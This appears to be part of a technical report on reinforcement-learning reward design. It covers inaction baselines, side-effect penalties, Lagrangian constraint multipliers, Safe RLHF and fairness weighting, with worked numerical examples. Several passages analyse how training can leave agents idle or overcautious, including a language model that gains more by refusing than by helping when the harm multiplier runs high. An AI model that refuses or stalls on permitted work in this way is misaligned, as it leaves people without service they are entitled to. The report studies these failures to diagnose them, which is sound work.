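Some designers build the comparison into the reward by subtracting what inaction would have scored. Abate, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading*, do this for solar plants in Denmark and Sweden. A plant's operator promises an output the day before, then settles any difference from the actual output at an imbalance price, unless they trade it away during the day.

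Suppose a plant produces 4 MWh more than promised, the imbalance price is €200 per MWh, and the reward is revenue minus the square of the remaining imbalance. Without a trade, the reward is 4 × 200 − 4² = 784. If the operator first sells 1 MWh at €210, the reward is 210 + 3 × 200 − 3² = 801.

| Action | Original score | Score relative to no trade |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 784 | 0 |
| Sell 1 MWh at €210 | 801 | 17 |
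| Sell 1 MWh at €190 | 781 | −3 |

The subtraction lowers every score by 784, so the ranking stays the same. Abate and colleagues prove this for their full reward. The amount they subtract depends only on the weather, the promise and the imbalance price, none of which the trading policy can affect.

The corrected score is easier to read, because its sign shows whether a policy does better than inaction. But the correction can't fix a reward that favours inaction. The closed clinic already scores 0 and the open one −1, so subtracting the score for inaction changes neither score.

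The correction may still help training. The subtracted amount varies greatly from day to day, and Abate and colleagues say this variation obscures the small gains from trading and pushes the agent towards inaction when prices are high. This is plausible, but they report no comparison of training with and without the correction.

In their results, a simple hand-written rule that traded every change in the forecast saved an average of €29,400 a year for a 10-megawatt plant, compared with €19,900 for the trained policy and nothing for inaction. This shows that trading can save money, but the rule's higher average doesn't prove that training failed, because the rule's results varied much more and the training also penalised risk.

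### When stopping is right

On most of the days that Abate and colleagues sampled to test their simulation, trading could earn almost nothing because the market price was close to the imbalance price. The best action was usually to do nothing, so a trading program that stayed idle on those days would be working properly.

Stopping is also right when every available action does more harm than good. For this reason, some rewards include a side-effect penalty, which discourages a system from disturbing things unrelated to its task. Two well-known versions, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, measure disturbance against a no-op baseline, which is what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

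Relative reachability subtracts points when an action makes other states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under inaction. A robot that breaks a vase loses points because no later action can bring back a room with an intact vase. Attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of extra goals and subtracts points when an action changes how well it could pursue them. In its basic form, the penalty for action a in state s is

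λ Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the null action, λ is the weight on the penalty, and Q_i is the total the agent could expect on extra goal i after taking the action. The null action always has a penalty of zero, because the two terms are then the same.

A penalty for disturbance favours inaction by design, so only the reward for the task can justify acting. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and 0 for staying still, and its penalty is the disturbance it causes multiplied by a weight λ. The direct route breaks a vase, for a disturbance of 6, and a longer route causes a disturbance of 1. With λ = 2, the direct route scores −2 and the longer one 8, so the robot takes the longer route. If furniture blocks that route, the robot stays where it is, as the designer intended. With λ above 10, it would never deliver anything, even with both routes open.

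A no-op baseline suits a machine that nobody relies on yet, but not an autopilot in mid-flight, because doing nothing then means releasing the controls, which disturbs the flight.

### Agents that did worse than nothing

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports what happened when agents trained with many different side-effect weights. The agents played SafeLife, a set of puzzles in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a grid. In one task they had to create new patterns without disturbing the existing ones. The score for comparing them was

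75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for all 1,000 steps scores 0, and every trained agent scored lower. Some earned fairly high rewards and others caused few side effects, but none did both.

If the weights in the score reflect what people want, switching off all of these agents is better than using any of them, but another policy might still be better than inaction. If reward is the share of the task completed, an agent that slowly finished half the job without disturbing anything would score 37.5. People could play a few levels carefully to test whether this is possible. A positive score would show that the agents were at fault. If even careful players scored below zero, the designer would have to ask whether 200 is too heavy a weight or the task isn't worth doing.

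A second task, removing patterns, was easier, and the agents generally scored well above zero. The side-effect weight made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and side effects soon dropped almost to zero as the agents stopped doing the task. In between, Weights & Biases found that both performance and safety got worse. The weights alone can't explain that, because an agent that does worse than another on both can't have the highest weighted sum. The agents in this middle range must therefore have failed to find the best policy for their own reward.

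In a third task, agents had to reach an exit past fragile green patterns and sturdier yellow ones. They did not reliably learn to choose the yellow route at any weight in the sweep. Raising the weight reduced the damage, but the damage remained substantial.

### Separating the three diagnoses

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes a test that separates a bad reward from bad training. Suppose a program lands a helicopter less smoothly than a human pilot. If the pilot's landing gets a higher reward, the reward ranks the two landings correctly and the learning algorithm needs work. If it gets the same reward or a lower one, the reward needs work. The pilot only has to be better than the program, not perfect.

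The test takes for granted that the human's way is better. With an idle system that may be false, so the designer has to check it separately:

1. Score inaction and the best available active policy under the exact reward used in training, from the same range of starting situations.
2. Show informed people the outcomes of both, including what happens to those who go without the service, and ask which they would choose.
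3. If they choose the active policy but it scores no higher than inaction, the reward is wrong. Correct its terms or weights and score both policies again.
4. If they choose the active policy and it scores higher, but the trained system is still idle, training failed.
5. If they choose inaction, look for a better active policy. If nobody can find one, inaction is right for now, and a reward that scores it lower needs correcting.

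A system can have more than one fault, so a designer who corrects the reward may find that the retrained system is still idle. The people in the second step may also disagree. For example, patients and budget managers could rank a clinic's closure differently, and they can't resolve that disagreement by calculation.

When training has failed, it helps to know which reward term is holding the agent back. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to predict the future total of each reward term separately. The robot gained points for moving forward and lost them for falling. Early in training it often stood still. It predicted almost no forward progress, and the penalty for falling influenced its actions more than the reward for moving did.

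The researchers then started the weight on falling at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, which significantly increased the robot's early progress. The robot also eventually learned to walk with a constant weight, so the original reward was sound. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the agent's predictions may be wrong. A robot that has never walked far has little basis for predicting how much reward walking would earn, so the first step of the procedure uses measured scores from a policy that can already do the task.

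## Weights adjusted by constraints during training

A designer often knows what outcome a system must reach without knowing which weight will produce it. The operator of the two districts may know that the service has to reach at least 8 people, but not whether that takes a service weight of 0.6 or 0.7. In a constrained decision problem, the operator states the requirement directly, and the task is to find the policy that does best on one objective while keeping the others within stated limits. A limit can be a floor, such as a minimum level of service, or a cap, such as a maximum number of accidents.

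OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an article announcing a set of test tasks for safe robots, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The fine is the weight on collisions. If the designer fixes it before training and trips pay well enough, the car may earn most by driving recklessly. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate as a constraint, and an algorithm then adjusts the fine during training until the car meets that rate.

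A cap also removes one advantage of doing nothing. Ray, Achiam and Amodei observe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the test tasks, that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing harm further isn't useful. A fixed penalty has no such point, so a parked car always scores slightly better on collisions than a careful one that has a rare scrape. Under a cap, both cars are acceptable as long as the careful one stays below the limit, so the choice between them depends on the trips they complete.

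### Finding the weight by trial

Let C(π) be the expected cost of policy π, B(π) the service it delivers and b the required service. The problem is to minimise C(π) subject to B(π) ≥ b. The standard method combines the two in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, w) = C(π) + w(b − B(π))

Here w is a multiplier, a weight that the algorithm changes during training. For any given w, the term wb is the same for every policy, so minimising L means maximising wB(π) − C(π). That is an ordinary weighted-sum reward with a service weight of w. The algorithm finds a good policy for the current weight, measures the service B that this policy delivers, and then updates the weight:

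w ← max(0, w + η(b − B))

The step size η controls how fast the weight changes. The weight rises when service falls short of the requirement, because b − B is then positive, and falls when service exceeds it. The maximum keeps the weight from going below zero, where the reward would penalise service. A cap on harm works the same way, with a multiplier that rises while harm is above the cap.

### A floor of eight people

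Suppose the operator of the two districts requires service for at least 8 people and otherwise wants to minimise the sum of energy, risk and three times the gap between the districts. Half service in both districts, x_A = x_B = 0.5, reaches exactly 8 people with a sum of 5.5. No policy that serves at least 8 people has a lower sum, because every policy's sum is at least 11/16 per person served, and 8 × 11/16 = 5.5. Serving only A at a level of 0.8 also reaches 8 people, but the gap penalty raises the sum to 6.4.

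No fixed service weight makes half service the only best policy. As the weight rises past the break-even value of 11/16 (0.6875), the best policy switches from shutdown to full service. At exactly 11/16, every level of service scores zero if both districts receive the same level, so half service ties with shutdown and full service.

The multiplier therefore moves back and forth across the break-even weight. The table starts at w = 0 with η = 0.05.

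| Round | Weight | Best policy | People served | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shutdown | 0 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Shutdown | 0 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Both in full | 16 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Shutdown | 0 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Both in full | 16 | −0.4 |

After the first round, service alternates between nobody and everybody. On average, the system serves 8 people at a cost of 5.5, the same as with half service. With a smaller step of η = 0.01, the system serves nobody for nine rounds while the weight climbs from 0 to 0.64, and then the weight alternates between 0.72 and 0.64. The weight moves less than with the larger step, but service still swings between 0 and 16 people.

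The alternation comes from the straight-line costs. In the earlier example of a single district with rising marginal costs, full service reached 10 people and the best service level was x = w − 0.5. Suppose the operator requires service for 5 people. With η = 0.05, the weight rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.94 and towards 1, while service rises from 0 to 2.5, 3.75 and towards 5. A fixed weight of 1 would give the same result, but with the multiplier the operator doesn't have to find that weight in advance.

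### What an average of eight can mean

If each round in the two-district table is a day of operation, everybody goes without service every other day. That may be tolerable for parcel deliveries but not for patients who need daily treatment. If the rounds are stages of training, the operator gets whichever policy was current when training stopped. Stopping after round 4 would deploy a switched-off system, even though the average over recent rounds looked perfect.

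An operator who tosses a coin each morning to choose between shutdown and full service also serves an expected 8 people at an expected cost of 5.5. Half service every day has the same expected totals, so a constraint on them allows both policies or neither. If regularity matters, the operator has to require it, for example by applying the floor to each day separately.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where only random choices work for an agent without memory. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring sites, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base where it can't stay for two steps in a row. Time at the base has a weight of 1. If both sites have weights below 1, the best policy returns to the base on every second step. If one site has a weight above 1 and higher than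 the other's, the best policy stays at that site forever. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies earn the same total reward. The right policy chooses between its two available moves at random with equal probability, and no weights make it the only best policy.

Calvo-Fullana and his co-authors solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. In their method, called state augmentation, the agent observes the current multipliers along with its surroundings, and it learns during training the best behaviour for each set of values. After training, it switches behaviour as the multipliers change. As long as a multiplier never hits zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the total shortfall so far. In the two districts, a weight of 0.8 means the service is 16 people behind.

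They prove that long-run averages then satisfy every constraint with probability 1, and that the objective comes close to its best possible value when η is small. The proof assumes that some policy can satisfy every constraint by some margin. In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs.

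Ordinary multiplier training also meets the requirements on average if it never stops, but it responds more slowly. In one run on the monitoring problem, the multiplier crossed the switching point after about 382,000 practice runs, but the policy changed only after about 390,000 because it had to relearn the other behaviour. Another option is to save the policies from training and pick one at random each time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical for neural networks because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour, so every version would have to be stored.

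None of these methods prevents the days without service. A stricter form of state augmentation tracks how much of a safety budget remains in each run. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier version in which the reward drops to minus infinity once the agent exceeds that budget, so the constraint must hold in practically every run. The paper replaces this with a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove limits on both the lost reward and the violations.

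### Multipliers in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues tested a multiplier on harder tasks in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box. They set the limit for contact with anything dangerous or fragile at 25 of the 1,000 time steps in each episode. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, using versions that ignored this contact and versions with a multiplier.

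The table shows the multiplier versions' results, scaled so that PPO without a constraint scores 1. The violation is how far the average cost exceeds the cap. The Point robot slides and turns, the Car has driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs.

| Robot | PPO: return | PPO: violation | TRPO: return | TRPO: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
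| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

The multipliers removed nearly all of the constraint violation, but also much of the useful work. The Doggo robot, which learned to walk and reach its goals when there was no constraint, came very close to meeting its cap but achieved almost nothing. It could have stood still or wandered about uselessly, since either would give a return of zero and a cap on harm allows both. Ray and colleagues ran each setting only three times and tested no fixed penalties, so we can't tell from their results whether multipliers are better than well-chosen weights.

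Many later methods try to steady the multiplier. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the standard update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising until the violation ends, and by then it is often too high. The agent then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls too far, and the cycle repeats.

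Their update adds a term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising:

w = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the cap, and I is the running total of Δ, which cannot go below zero. D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. The K_D term lets the multiplier rise before the agent reaches the cap. In a difficult Doggo task, adding only the K_P term damped the oscillations at caps of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

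If the policy jumped to the best response in every round, the extra terms could not produce half service in the two districts, because no weight makes half service the only best response. But real training usually changes a policy in small steps, and damping can then make service settle at half.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a safety-budget method, found no significant difference between the PID update and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. The table shows some of its results for a simulated car driving to a goal, measured during training.

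| Method | Task score | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Safety budget | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier lowered the average cost compared with training without a constraint, but the worst 1 per cent of outcomes had a higher cost. The safety budget almost eliminated the cost and lowered the task score by only about 5 per cent. This suggests that a strict limit need not stop an agent from doing its task, at least when the task can be done safely. The budget method's own developers made the comparison.

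### Helpfulness with a cap on harm

*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a multiplier to train language models. Human raters judge responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and each set of judgements is used to train a model that scores that quality. The language model then learns to maximise expected helpfulness, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, while keeping expected harm at or below a cap. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier λ from a moving average of recent harm scores. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same scheme for models that also accept images.

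Refusing every request keeps harm low but scores poorly on helpfulness, so it is the best policy only if no useful answer keeps harm under the cap. The multiplier, λ, poses a greater risk. *Safe RLHF* divides the combined objective by 1 + λ to keep the training steps a sensible size, which gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ). That weight is one-half at λ = 1 and one-tenth at λ = 9. If λ rises that high after a run of harmful answers, the model can gain far more by refusing than by helping until λ comes down.

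The cap also applies to an average, so with a limit of 0.1 per response, a model may give 99 harmless answers and one with a harm score of 10. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several follow-up methods that address this, including HC-RLHF, which requires the model to meet the limit with high statistical confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm while the model generates a response.

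Another follow-up, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), addresses the risk of stopping training at a bad moment. It claims that, with a modified update, the final policy converges, not only the average of all the policies produced during training. This guarantee is more useful to a developer who intends to release the last version of a model.

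### Constraints or fixed penalties?

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper about deep learning in general, makes the broadest case against fixed weights. It argues that designers should write non-negotiable requirements as constraints, partly for the sake of accountability. Relaxing a constraint from 8 people to 6 is a visible decision that others can challenge, whereas lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect and look like routine tuning.

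They also show that sometimes no fixed weight gives the right answer. In their example, the goal is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε, such as 0.5. The right answer is the x at which sin(x) equals ε. If the penalty weight on sin(x) is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If the weight is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but leaves cos(x) higher than necessary. If the weight is exactly 1, 0 and π/2 tie for the minimum, and the right answer still scores worse than both.

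An ordinary multiplier doesn't converge in this problem either. A version with damping similar to that of Stooke and colleagues reached the right answer for every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tested.

In another test, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights covering six orders of magnitude, then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the penalty weights came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the probability at 54 per cent or lower, and the other six raised it to at least 75 per cent. The multiplier hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes and reached 84 per cent accuracy when it did, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty weight that came closest to the target.

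The comparison slightly favours the multiplier, since Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between penalty weights of 1 and 2.15 might well have found one that worked. But each extra weight requires another training run. When they required a neural network to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, finding a satisfactory fixed weight took seven full runs. A multiplier can do this in one run, and in their timings it made each run only 2 to 5 per cent longer.

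Ramirez and colleagues also answer five objections. They accept the most important one, that many objectives are preferences with no natural threshold, and recommend penalties for those. They also concede that fixed penalties are simple and often work acceptably, that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a system may meet a requirement on its training data but break it in use. They reply that fixed penalties share the last two problems. This is fair, but damping adds settings to tune, so some trial and error remains.

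*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues against using multiplier methods for language models. It says these methods guarantee good results only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't useful. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the model exceeds the limit.

This kind of penalty behaves differently from a plain weighted sum. Suppose the operator of the two districts gives no credit for service itself, but subtracts λ points for each person fewer than 8 served that day. The score is then −cost − λ × max(0, 8 − B).

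| Policy | People served | Cost | Score, λ = 0.6 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | −4.8 | −8 | −80 |
| Half service in both | 8 | 5.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Both in full | 16 | 11 | −11 | −11 | −11 |

For any λ above 11/16, half service is the single best policy, because each person short of the floor reduces the reward by more than the cost of serving them, and serving anyone beyond the floor earns nothing. Alternating between shutdown and full service no longer scores as well, averaging −9.5 at λ = 1. The service floor that Chowdhury and colleagues used for disaster relief has the same form.

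Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism, so the two sides are fairly close. Both want the designer to state the required level, but they disagree about whether the weight should then change. A fixed weight is attractive for a service floor because the operator can set λ high without causing oversupply. However, the theory in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* requires very large weights. To keep the violation below ε, the weight must be at least the maximum reward divided by ε, which is 100 for a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1. In practice, the paper uses a moderate weight, for which the guarantee may not hold.

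Hard limits can also be wrong. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. With fixed weights, a sufficiently valuable task eventually outweighs the rule, even where people would never approve of breaking it. A strict prohibition prevents this, but it cannot adapt to later experience and does harm if the rule is mistaken. A multiplier has a similar weakness. If the operator of the two districts bases the floor on an outdated population figure, the weight will keep rising until the system serves people who have moved away, no matter what it sacrifices to do so.

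### How multipliers can lead back to inaction

A cap on harm doesn't by itself prevent inaction. If the operator asks for the lowest energy use subject to a limit on risk, shutdown uses no energy and meets the limit, so the multiplier stays at zero. The operator has to either require a minimum level of service or make service the objective. If the operator instead asks to serve the most people at a total cost of at most 5.5, the answer is again 8 people.

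Ray and colleagues discuss the related criticism that constraints just replace the problem of writing a correct reward with that of writing correct constraints. They reply that designers can learn constraints from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting people applies to a robot whatever it is building. This is a good argument for separating prohibitions from tasks, but a switched-off robot would still satisfy a list that contains only prohibitions.

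A floor and a cap can also conflict. Suppose the operator requires service for 8 people and caps the total cost at 4, when the cheapest way to serve 8 people costs 5.5. Let v be the multiplier for the cost cap. The operator still wants to minimise cost, so the policy maximises

wB − (1 + v)C

Shutdown violates the floor on people served, which raises w, and full service violates the cap on cost, which raises v. With η = 0.05 for both, the system eventually runs in about 46 per cent of rounds. It serves 7.3 people on average at an average cost of 5.0, so it meets neither requirement. Both weights grow without limit, with w rising by about 3.5 and v by about 5.1 every 100 rounds.

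The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues doesn't apply here, because no policy meets both constraints. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a warning that its constraint may be impossible to satisfy. If it is, more training won't help, and the operator has to accept a higher cost or a lower level of service.

Even when the constraints are compatible, a multiplier can overshoot and make an agent stop acting when it would otherwise have learned to work safely. Suppose a cap allows 25 units of harm per episode and an untrained agent causes 105. With η = 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.8 per round and reaches 8 after ten rounds. If the agent then stops acting, harm is 25 below the cap, so the multiplier falls by only 0.25 per round and takes 32 rounds to return to zero. With a cap of 5, it would rise to 10 in the same ten rounds and then take 200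 rounds to fall back. A stricter cap slows recovery because an idle agent, which causes no harm, is below the cap by only the value of the cap.

The agent may start acting again before the multiplier reaches zero, but in the meantime it gets no practice. It can also fall into the learning trap described earlier.

Stooke and colleagues saw something similar, though less extreme. Making the ordinary multiplier 100 times faster removed the oscillations in cost but lowered the robot's returns, apparently because the weight swung between its extremes, leaving little time to learn the task. With damping and the slower setting, returns stayed high. Overshoot might also explain Doggo's zero return in the earlier experiments, but nobody has isolated the cause. The later Doggo experiments used looser caps of 50 to 200.

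A service floor has the opposite tendency, because if its multiplier overshoots, the system provides too much service for a while. The risk of inaction comes at the start of training, because a multiplier that begins at zero gives the system no reason to act. Ramirez and colleagues note that any other starting value is as arbitrary as a fixed penalty weight, although training can correct it. In the two-district example, starting the multiplier at 0.8 would avoid the shutdown in the first two rounds.

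Using a floor and a cap together also shortens any period of inaction. While the agent is idle, the multiplier on harm falls and the multiplier on service rises by ηb each round, so the reward for resuming work keeps growing.

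## Weights that follow the distribution of outcomes

A multiplier changes a weight until the system meets a stated limit. Other methods change the weights according to how well the system is doing, and for whom. This report calls them distribution-adaptive weighting, which is a description rather than a settled technical term. The weights can depend on the spread of outcomes across people, so that whoever is worst off counts most. They can depend on the spread of reward signals across training samples, so that training concentrates on what the system has not yet learned. Or they can depend on the system's current situation, such as how unequally it is sharing resources.

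### The largest weight for the worst-off

The generalised Gini welfare function sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each position in the ranking a fixed weight. If v₁ is the lowest outcome and v_n the highest, the score is

G = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_n > 0

The weights are assigned by rank, so the largest weight always goes to whoever is currently worst off. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this function, making each weight half the one before. For two people, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to sum to 1.

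Suppose one person gets 1 unit of a service and another gets 0.5. With a weight of 2/3 on the lower outcome and 1/3 on the higher, the score is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1, or about 0.67. Shutting the service down scores 0, so running it is better. A gap penalty alone reverses this ranking, because running the service scores −0.5 and shutting it down scores 0.

The function does contain a gap penalty. For two people, it equals half of

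total − (w₁ − w₂) × gap

The weight on the gap, w₁ − w₂, is always below 1, so levelling down never raises the score. With any number of people, every weight is positive, so taking something away from anyone lowers the score.

A large enough running cost still makes shutdown the best policy. If running the service costs C points and the designer subtracts them from G, shutdown scores higher when C is above 0.67. The threshold is lower if the designer lists the cost as one more entry beside the people, because the cost is then the lowest entry and gets the largest weight. With three entries and weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, running the service scores 2/7 − 4C/7, so shutdown scores higher once C is above 0.5. With equal weights on the three entries, C would have to exceed 1.5. Siddique and colleagues assume that every entry is a user with the same claim to good treatment, and adding an energy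 bill to the list breaks that assumption.

### Soft maximin and other curves

Soft maximin replaces the lowest outcome with a smooth approximation to it. One common form is

M = −(1/k) × ln[(e^(−kv₁) + … + e^(−kv_n)) ÷ n]

A small k gives nearly the average outcome, and a large k gives nearly the lowest. With k = 2 and outcomes of 1 and 0.5, a small gain for the worse-off person has a weight of 0.73, and the same gain for the other person has a weight of 0.27. These effective weights depend on the gap between the outcomes. If the outcomes were 1 and 0.99, the effective weights would be almost equal, while the rank weights would still be 2/3 and 1/3.

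The designer can also apply a curve to each person's outcome and then average the results. The table compares the rules when the designer subtracts the cost afterwards.

| Rule | Score for 1 and 0.5 | Score for 0 and 0 | Shutdown wins if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap penalty alone | −0.5 | 0 | Wins at any cost |
| Rank weights, 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Soft maximin, k = 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
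| Average square root | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Average of ln(v + 0.01) | −0.33 | −4.61 | 4.27 |
| Average of ln(v) | −0.35 | −∞ | Never wins |

The plain logarithm rules out shutdown at any finite cost, provided some policy gives everybody something. If one person is impossible to serve, every policy scores minus infinity, so none ranks above another. Programmers avoid this by adding a small constant, which acts as a hidden service weight. Raising the constant from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the cost at which shutdown becomes the best policy from 4.27 to 2.09.

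The square root has a different advantage. If the penalty falls in proportion as the system reduces its service, a small enough amount of service is always worthwhile, because the curve is very steep near zero. This is no longer guaranteed if starting the service carries a fixed penalty.

Soft maximin is even more sensitive than rank weighting to a cost listed alongside people's outcomes. Shutdown becomes the best policy once the cost exceeds 0.46 at k = 2, or 0.11 at k = 10.

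### Results from fair reinforcement learning

Siddique and colleagues' policy-gradient methods train on the rank-weighted function by estimating each user's expected return, sorting the estimates, attaching the weights in that order and improving the weighted sum. The order, and so each user's weight, can change at the next update. The researchers tested the methods on three simulations: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights for four roads, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers.

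In all three, agents trained on the function spread outcomes more evenly than agents trained with the same algorithms on the plain average. In the wildlife simulation, the worse-off species also did better, though the combined population was smaller. Each comparison averages 20 or 50 runs, so the pattern is reliable. But the only fixed weights tested were equal ones, and a fixed extra weight on the scarcer species might have had a similar effect.

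A designer who can't justify exact weights can use Lorenz dominance instead. The Lorenz vector of an allocation lists running totals, starting with the worst-off person. For outcomes of 1 and 0.5 it is (0.5, 1.5), and for shutdown it is (0, 0). One allocation Lorenz-dominates another if its vector is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. For two people, the rank-weighted score is

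G = (w₁ − w₂) × (first total) + w₂ × (second total)

Both multipliers are positive, so an allocation that Lorenz-dominates another has a higher score under every set of decreasing weights.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) trains a single neural network to carry out many policies, aiming for those that no other policy Lorenz-dominates. The decision-maker then picks one. A setting λ controls how strict the dominance test is. At λ = 0 the test compares running totals of the sorted outcomes. At λ = 1 it compares the sorted outcomes position by position, which leaves more policies to choose from.

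They tested the method on planning a transport line in Xi'an and in Amsterdam. They sorted neighbourhoods into 2 to 10 groups by house price, and the reward was the share of travel demand that the line satisfied for each group. They report that their method outperformed common multi-objective methods, particularly with many groups.

Lorenz dominance doesn't always rule out an allocation that leaves somebody with nothing. Michailidis and colleagues point out that the allocations (8, 0) and (3, 4) have Lorenz vectors of (0, 8) and (3, 7), so neither dominates the other. Rank weights of 2/3 on the smaller value and 1/3 on the larger would favor (3, 4), which scores 3.33, over (8, 0), which scores 2.67.

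Treating a cost as a separate objective can keep shutdown on the list of acceptable policies. In the two-district example, full service reaches 10 people in A and 6 in B and costs 11 points. With the cost as a third entry, the running totals, starting from the lowest entry, are −11, −5 and 5. Shutdown's totals are 0, 0 and 0, so full service doesn't dominate it. The transport reward contains no costs, so a line that serves anybody dominates building nothing. In a separate test with fuel use as an objective, Michailidis and colleagues could apply only the basic version of their method, without the two variants that steer training away from lopsided outcomes.

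### Moving weight between reward signals

Language models often train on several rewards at once, and some are much easier to earn than others. A model may learn to use the right format within a few dozen steps but need all of training to improve its answers. Once every attempt in a group earns the full format reward, that reward no longer distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models to solve mathematics problems with three rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. At each step, their method computes a gradient g_i for each objective, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would improve that objective fastest. It then calculates each objective's influence and updates its weight:

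I_i = g_i · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n)

w_i ← w_i × exp(ηI_i/μ)

Here η is the learning rate, μ is a constant that restrains the change, and the dot is the dot product, which is large when two gradients are long and point the same way. The method then rescales the weights to sum to 1. An objective gains weight if it still has a lot of room to improve or if improving it also helps the others.

The table compares this method with three sets of fixed weights on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives accuracy, answer length in tokens and clarity. The fixed-weight column shows the range across the three sets.

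| Training algorithm | Fixed weights | Gradient-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.0–83.6%, 831–861, 94.8–96.0% | 83.6%, 650, 98.0% |
| REINFORCE | 75.5–76.4%, 1,336–1,375, 82.5–85.0% | 80.2%, 1,202, 86.8% |
| RLOO | 81.5–83.0%, 824–1,100, 90.5–94.0% | 82.0%, 701, 98.0% |

Answers became shorter and clearer under all three algorithms, and accuracy rose noticeably under one. Training also reached its best results about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, lower than in any of the fixed sets (0.25 to 0.375). The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of changing the weights during training from the benefit of ending up with better ones.

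Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by up to 2 when the model reaches a new compromise between the objectives. Under GRPO with accuracy-focused weights, this method improved all three measures, but with equal weights accuracy fell slightly. Scaling all the weights together can't change which policy scores highest.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, use a cheaper rule called AdaReward, which needs only the average of each reward and no separate gradients. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to compare two answers by writing out a panel discussion and then giving a verdict. It has four rewards: for the right verdict, useful discussion, efficiency and format. Every five steps, the rule measures how far each average reward R̄ falls short of a target ρ and updates the weight:

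target weight = w × (1 + α(ρ − R̄))

w ← 0.3w + 0.7 × target weight

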